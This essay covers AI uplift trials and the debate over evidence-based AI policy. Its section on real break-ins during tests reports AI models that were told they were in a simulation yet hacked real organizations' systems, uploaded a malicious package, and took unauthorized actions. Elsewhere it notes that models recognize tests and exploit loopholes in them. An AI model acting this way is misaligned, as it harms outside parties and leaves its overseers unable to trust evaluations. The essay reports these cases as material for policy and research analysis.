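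The interval is this wide because hardly anyone finished. When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and practiced forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted 12% and 27%, which was also far too high. At the control group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise completion to about 12%.

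Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true figure has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions are right. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis only after they knew how few people had finished.

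Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The result supports this if "large" means fivefold, but not if it means double. The forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect. The trial is evidence against AI of that generation giving beginners that much help. But the forecasters' outbreak figure is a guess, and they had just overestimated how many beginners would finish.

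### Four times as accurate on a computer

A second study from early 2026 seems to contradict the first. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

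The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI, but had the other ten alternate between the two. Alternating is less reliable than random assignment, but it is unlikely to produce a fourfold difference.

Better AI doesn't explain the contrast either, because people in both studies could use much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The more likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. A correct answer about laboratory work is a surrogate outcome for doing the work, just as a steadier heartbeat was a surrogate for survival in the trial of heart drugs. To turn good answers into finished work, a beginner has to ask the right question, notice when the reply is wrong, choose the right materials and carry out each step by hand.

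There is evidence of problems at several of these points. In the computer study, the AI models often scored higher alone than the beginners using them did, so the beginners were not using the models to their full ability. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the AI, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

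#### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many people took the laboratory result to show that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported what the AI had told participants in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task included a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed that step, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan. If those are the right people to count, the success rate was 41%.

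On this reading, bad advice contributed more to the problem and poor manual skills contributed less. The reanalysis is weaker evidence than the trial, because the 29 were not a random group, and someone who spots a bad plan may also be more careful at the bench. But it bears on how long the trial's result will stay relevant, because beginners' manual skills will be much the same next year, while Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the 2025 models' mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better.

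Benchmarks go out of date as well. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer reveal anything about what newer models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which people also consider most relevant to real risks. Some of the gap between answering questions and helping with laboratory work seems to remain. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

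The laboratory trial also used a surrogate, though a much closer one than a written test. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, and its participants did the tasks separately without joining them into one project. A real attacker would have to get the supplies and join the tasks alone, but might have years to practice with AI.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took part in a trial that METR (2026) has since tried to repeat. They listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. This result is among the field's best arguments for running trials, because even experts misjudged how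 AI affected their own work.

The repeat began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Repeat, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Repeat, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

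Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data an unreliable signal, so the apparent change from AI slowing people down to slightly speeding them up may not be real. More programmers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people too. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

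Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 40 hours to 25, or by 37.5%. If she holds back from the trial four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures a fall from 24 hours to 21, or 12.5%. If she holds back all five, it finds no effect. Randomizing can't correct this, because it balances only the tasks that people submit. The parachute trial had the same flaw in an extreme form.

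The way programmers now work with AI caused other problems. Some left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken.

METR thinks that the true saving was probably larger than the measured one, and that AI had become more useful since early 2025. Both claims are plausible, but nobody knows how large the error is, because programmers held back the tasks on which they *expected* AI to help most, and such expectations were badly wrong in the first trial.

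### Trials with newer models and other outcomes

One way around these refusals is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. The pilot randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older one reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone gets the same task, so participants can't hold any tasks back. But the trial compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. Both models are also much newer than the ones in Active Site's trial.

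Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon ran a larger study of misuse, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 people with limited scientific training write attack plans for invented scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased AI model, some used only ordinary internet search, and a third group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing how each had been produced. The researchers counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written with the model and in plans revised with it.

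By that test, the model gave material help with one of the four kinds of weapon. The developers then changed its training and filters, and in repeat tests it no longer crossed the threshold. The rule about new and revised plans mattered because, for at least one kind of weapon, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so an expert's grade is again a surrogate. If Active Site's experience is a guide, better written plans may lead to a much smaller improvement in practice.

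In education, the choice of outcome can change the conclusion. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 69 children and teenagers learned to program. Those with an AI assistant did 1.67 standard deviations better during the training, but no better on a test without AI immediately afterwards. In another trial, 572 students studied Esperanto for about half an hour. Those with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions, and on an exam without it they scored about the same as students who had only been able to browse the web. Schools care what pupils can do once the AI is gone, while someone worried about misuse cares what a person can do with it, and a trial that measures only one of these can't answer the other question.

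Speed can be similarly misleading. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a small randomized study of AI help with reproducing the results of scientific papers. People worked faster with AI and recovered better when they got stuck. But the researchers had no independently verified answers, so they could not tell whether the faster work was also correct.

### What can go wrong in an AI trial

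Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Most of the difficulties they describe would be familiar to a medical trialist, but AI makes several worse.

| Problem | Why it arises | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI changes during the trial | Companies update their models, sometimes without saying so | Get the company to keep one version available |
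| The control group uses AI anyway | People have AI at home, and search engines display AI answers | Supply locked devices, and let people admit breaches without penalty |
| Participants share what they learn | Classmates and colleagues talk | Schedule the groups at different times |
| Participants know which group they are in | Nobody has a placebo for a chatbot | Blind the people who grade the work |
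| Skill with AI varies | Good results depend on knowing what to ask | Train everyone first, or balance the groups on experience |
| The task covers only one route to the outcome | A trial has to be narrow enough to run | Say which routes remain untested |

Paskov and colleagues regard only the first of these as new with AI. One of their interviewees noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, although its name had not changed. How much such a change harms a trial depends on which participants it affects. The whole AI group in Active Site's trial gained access to new models at the same time, twice in August 2025, so the comparison between the groups stayed fair, but the result is for a mixture of models instead of one.

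Researchers are now trying to agree on standards. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, propose 33 guidelines, drawn largely from older fields, and advise treating each trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users. They also want a stricter threshold for new causal claims, a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. To keep 80% power, a trial would then need about 70% more participants. The stricter threshold makes sense for a company's claim that its product doubles productivity. It seems wrong for a possible danger, because it makes a real effect easier to miss, and Active Site's trial was already too small by the ordinary standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI developers, asks researchers to say how large an effect their study could have missed, which takes less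 effort and is probably more useful.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do rather than test for a single effect, since nobody is yet using these studies to make a simple yes-or-no decision. The notebooks and transcripts from Active Site's trial support part of this argument, because they revealed more about why AI failed to help than the completion rates did. But a description of AI users alone can't show which of them would have succeeded without AI. Active Site collected both kinds of evidence in one trial, so there seems little reason to choose between them.

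### Which risks a trial can reach

Uplift trials suit risks that come from AI helping a person, such as by making a beginner more capable or an expert faster. But they measure averages over the people who enroll, so they can miss rare successes. Suppose AI lets 1 beginner in 1,000 finish a dangerous project that nobody could finish without it. In a group of 77 people with AI, there is about a 93% chance that nobody would finish and the trial would detect no effect. Among a million users, about a thousand could finish. Real attackers don't volunteer for studies, so researchers use students and professionals as stand-ins. They also can't learn much from a trial with beginners about trained scientists, who can recognize bad advice.

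Trials of this kind do not measure risks that come from an AI system's own conduct, such as deceiving the people who oversee it. Researchers can randomly vary a model's instructions and count how often it misbehaves, which is a sound test of the effect of those instructions. But they want to know how the model will behave in situations they have not thought of, perhaps with more at stake and nobody checking. NASA faced the same problem when it launched Challenger in colder weather than on any earlier launch.

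Trials also can't measure AI's effects on a whole society, because they need a control group that the treatment doesn't affect. A trial might show that AI lets a translator do twice as much work in a day, but it could not show what happens to translators' pay once all of them have it. Researchers could randomly assign whole towns, as the Bangladeshi mask trial assigned villages, but translators compete with people in other towns, and it would be hard to find a town where nobody already uses AI.

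## The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent kinds of AI disaster that had never happened. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties.

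Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Its opponents had argued that it lacked evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter to Newsom in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". But Transformer, a publication about AI, pointed out that he also said "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

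Following both principles is difficult when the risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts harmfully and nobody can stop it. A trial would need a second world without the system as a control group, and the outcome it measured would be the disaster itself.

### The call for a high standard

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers, including Bommasani and Arora, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a statement on what governments should do instead. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard". They worried that a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

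They defined neither phrase, which makes the standard hard to apply. SB 1047 fell somewhere between a rule that developers must report accidents, which commits a government to little, and a ban on training larger models, which commits it to a great deal. They still wanted governments to act in the meantime, and recommended more transparency from developers, reports of misuse after a model's release, and possibly a register of the most capable models.

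They also recommended studying marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to that of existing technology such as search engines. If 20 beginners in 1,000 could complete a dangerous task with a search engine and 23 could with AI, the marginal risk would be 3 in 1,000. Uplift trials try to measure this difference. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further and argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand the marginal risks.

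Marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines, helps regulators assess misuse because it keeps them from blaming AI for what people could already do. It is much less helpful for loss of control. Search engines pose no such risk, so the marginal risk equals the total risk, and comparing AI with them makes that risk no easier to estimate.

The most practical proposal from Bommasani and colleagues was a blueprint matching conditions, such as a model having a particular capability, with policies for governments to adopt if those conditions arose. People who disagree about whether a danger is coming could still agree on what to do if it came. Transformer noted that this closely resembles "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises safeguards in advance. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, the developer would not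 release it until determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it.

The trigger for such a commitment has to be something tests can detect before an AI catastrophe occurs. Transformer favored a law that made companies write their own commitments and keep them, as SB 1047 would have done, but considered it too early for legislators to specify what the commitments should be.

### What counts as evidence about AI

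After the veto, Newsom asked three academics for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the call for a high standard. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe that evidence-based policy has often favored randomized trials in fields with stronger scientific foundations than AI, such as medicine. They therefore use a broader definition of evidence that includes historical cases, modeling, simulations, and tests in which people try to make a system fail.

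This has precedent, because standards of evidence already differ between fields. Health policy relies mostly on trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts.

The California report gives nuclear weapons as an example of prediction without observation, since nobody needs to see one explode to know that it would do enormous harm. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima supports this point, because nobody had tested its design in full. But physicists had already measured how uranium atoms split and could calculate much of what would follow. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave, so a simulation of loss of control depends far more on its designers' assumptions.

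Arguments from historical cases also depend on which cases are chosen. The California report cites the tobacco and oil industries, which misled the public about known dangers, although Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume that AI companies have the same motives. A skeptic could instead cite genetically modified food, which many people feared but researchers have not found to be less healthy than other food.

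Grading evidence matters more when evidence is defined broadly, because otherwise a careful simulation and a loose historical analogy both just count as evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts AI with public health, where GRADE helps officials decide which evidence is credible. Bommasani would count theory and simulation as rigorous if the methods are sound and transparent and other researchers can replicate them.

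He also finds that AI has no established process for reaching scientific consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, learn from the UN's climate panel, whose scientists meet repeatedly, use standard terms for degrees of likelihood, and publish their disagreements.

### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think that calls for a high standard of evidence get the order wrong. Their argument has four steps:

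1. The available evidence about AI is biased, so a government that relies on it will neglect some risks.
2. Waiting will not correct this, because companies hold much of the missing evidence and often have reasons not to publish it.
3. Limited knowledge can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation, which restricts what developers may do. It is a reason to *adopt* process regulation, which governs how they work and what they must document or report.
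4. Governments should therefore begin with process rules that produce evidence.

In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule.

For the first step, they describe six sources of bias.

| Source of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Companies disclose selectively | Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, and the company never published a report on why |
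| Some effects are hard to measure | Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people, but it may still express subtler prejudices |
| Some disasters have no precedent | A system can work well for years before it fails, as the space shuttle did |
| AI researchers are an unrepresentative group | Work on fairness reflects Western concerns about race and gender more than Indian ones about caste |
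| Researchers value performance | In 100 influential papers, values related to performance greatly outnumbered users' rights and ethical principles |
| Industry is involved in research | Large technology companies have funded or employed most academic computer scientists, by one count |

Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 people who called for a high standard had ties to technology companies that the original statement did not list. The statement should have listed those ties, but they don't show that the argument was wrong. The tobacco companies' demand for proof of harm is a reason to be suspicious when an industry asks for more evidence, but people with no financial interest can ask for it too.

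The six biases show that the evidence is incomplete, but not that the undiscovered risks are large. Incomplete evidence is enough to support Casper and colleagues' conclusion, because a government that doesn't know the size of a risk has a reason to find out.

The second step is the strongest, because companies have a legal incentive not to record what they know. Lawyers advise them to be careful about describing dangers in writing, since opponents may use the documents in court, as happened to Ford in a case about an unsafe car. A company that investigates a risk thoroughly can therefore end up in a worse legal position than one that never looked. Requiring every developer to document its risks would remove the advantage of staying silent.

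Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after its release, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had wholly or partly met 14 of them. The United Kingdom had met only one, by setting up an institute to study AI risks.

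### Who brings evidence to regulators

Companies could distort the evidence through the public comments they submit to federal agencies. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They wanted to know whether businesses were overwhelming regulators with technical material, a tactic that scholars call information capture.

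Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a possible delaying tactic.

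The study can't show motives, and the companies that ask for evidence-based policy may not be the ones that cite few sources. Counting citations also doesn't measure their quality. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited more government and legal sources than individual firms did, so some firms may have relied on them to provide sources. Companies can also influence officials in other ways, including by lobbying and testifying to Congress.

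Universities cited their own work more often than businesses did. The commenter's own institution produced 40% of the research works cited in university comments, compared with 16% in business comments. Nearly 42% of all research citations were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed when the comments were submitted. A strict evidence standard that excluded unreviewed work would therefore remove a large part of the research that regulators receive about AI.

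### Burden and overreach

Developers might object that 15 new requirements would be too burdensome. Casper and colleagues answer that paperwork is much less of a burden than a ban, and that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. They consider the harm of making a few extra companies register "practically negligible". That is plausible for registration but less so for an independent assessment of every frontier model, and they do not estimate what the whole list would cost.

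The distinction between process and substance is also not always clear. If a developer must wait for an outside assessor's report before releasing a model, a slow assessor has the same effect as a temporary ban. SB 1047 combined the two by requiring plans and audits and forbidding the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Another objection is that reporting rules will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is a good answer as long as the information is balanced. But incident reports record harms and leave out benefits, so legislators who saw only that reports were increasing could easily conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous when people were just using it more.

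### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

More testing before release may not solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. Medical researchers have to worry about patients who know they are in a trial, but the drug itself cannot detect that it is being tested.

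The dilemma is less severe for rules that produce evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a kind of AI system will cause 1,000 units of harm, and a ban costing 100 units would prevent it. The expected harm is 50 units, so the ban is not worth its cost. Now suppose that a reporting rule costs 1 unit and would reveal a real danger in time to impose the ban. The expected cost falls to 6 units, 1 for the reports and 5 for the 5% chance of needing the ban. Even if the reports had only a 1 in 10 chance of revealing a real danger, the rule would be expected to save more than it cost.

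All this assumes that the warning comes before the disaster. If the disaster itself is the first clear sign of danger, the reports achieve nothing and the government has to decide using the original 5%.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no one can supply that 5%. Casper and colleagues quote the pair's book *AI Snake Oil*, which calls estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI "not meaningful", because no past data exist to calibrate the predictions. Insurers can count earlier fires and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record or calculation to rely on. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among practiced forecasters.

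Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would hardly settle who was right. Suppose one forecaster puts its probability at 10% and another at 1%, and no catastrophe happens. The first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the outcome favors the second by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

This is a strong objection to treating such numbers as measurements, but it also counts against confidently calling the risk negligible, and a government still has to decide what to do.

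Some of the predictions behind the worry can also be tested. Chemists predicted in 1974 that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, which gave scientists a reason to look for damage. The United States banned the gases from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Researchers who worry about loss of control have predicted that models would behave differently when they recognized a test, and developers can check this without waiting for a catastrophe. But the chemists could test the important reactions in a laboratory, while the steps from a model that recognizes tests to one that escapes control are much less certain.

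Narayanan and Kapoor's own position depends less on forecasts. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In November 2026 they joined Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the 2024 statement, to announce a new research organization. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects.

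They now want to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, to give society early warning. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The plan is consistent with the earlier objection, because measuring what AI can do today doesn't require estimating the probability of disaster.

They also want to make resilience central to managing AI risks. Better-secured software, for example, is useful whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system, and however likely a catastrophe is. Resilience is less helpful against the most extreme forms of loss of control, which could leave a society unable to recover.

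### What the new state laws reveal

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. It took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarize those assessments when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

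New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

These laws could produce several kinds of evidence. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published plan, employees can reveal what the plan leaves out, and officials can look for patterns in incidents at different companies. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended much of this in the California report. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI researchers from around the world also ask governments to set up reporting that generates evidence. By contrast, the federal Evidence Act requires agencies to plan their own research but doesn't require AI companies to disclose anything.

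How much the incident reports reveal will depend on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore have a serious near miss without having to report it.

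### Real break-ins during tests

Several near misses became public in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The models were running without the safeguards of released versions, which is normal in such tests. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that one of the models uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

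Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had already blamed its own security practices and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%). This rate applies only to one model without its usual safeguards in one kind of test.

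Such cases are informative even without a control group, because one well-documented example shows that something can happen. After OpenAI and Anthropic made their first disclosures in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two companies' disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Meta and Google have since confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

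The incidents are much weaker evidence about how often models behave this way. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four. Most of those transcripts gave Claude little or no opportunity to break into a computer, so four in 481 million doesn't measure how often it would do so when it could. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so it could have missed cases that a different reviewer would have caught.

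The break-ins establish even less about catastrophe. The models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, and they may have broken in partly because they had been told that nothing was real. Researchers could test that explanation by randomly varying what they tell a model in a properly isolated environment. The incidents are evidence of recklessness, but a catastrophe would probably also require a system that resisted correction and could defeat the people trying to stop it. The incidents provide hardly any evidence of either condition.

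The four break-ins do support the argument for rules that produce evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) indicates that the company began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. One break-in happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find the evidence in its own files until August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report any of the four, since none is known to have injured anyone.

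### Which lessons from medicine carry over

A drug stays off the market while its maker gathers evidence, but people go on using AI systems while a government gathers evidence about them. Requiring strong evidence before the government acts therefore protects the public from untested drugs but not from untested AI systems.

Simply reversing the burden of proof would not work either. A drug company can run a trial to show that its product helps patients, but no developer can prove that a system will never escape control, so a law that required such proof would be a ban. If the law instead required proof of catastrophe, everything would be permitted until one happened. Some developers have taken a middle position. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help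 beginners develop biological weapons.

AI developers choose which test results to release, much as medical researchers did when they left unfavorable antidepressant trials unpublished. Requiring developers to register important safety tests in advance and report every result would make selective reporting much harder.

GRADE's exception for treatments with modest benefits and possibly catastrophic harm allows a strong recommendation against them on weak evidence. Frontier AI may have very large benefits, so it doesn't automatically qualify for that exception. But people who cite medicine as a reason to demand strong evidence before any strict rule are asking for a higher standard of evidence than the one used in medicine.

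The ranking of study designs also works for risks from people using AI, where uplift trials are possible. It helps little with loss of control, because nearly all the evidence would rank at the bottom, whether it was a well-tested mechanism or a guess. The questions that distinguish strong mechanistic evidence from weak would be more useful there, starting with how many of the steps toward a catastrophe researchers have tested.

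Medicine also has a better model for incident reporting than SB 53. Since 1964, British doctors have been able to report a suspected side effect on a yellow card without first proving that the drug caused it. Most reports establish very little on their own, but regulators can use them together to decide what to investigate. An equivalent for AI would collect reports of break-ins like Anthropic's even when nobody was hurt.
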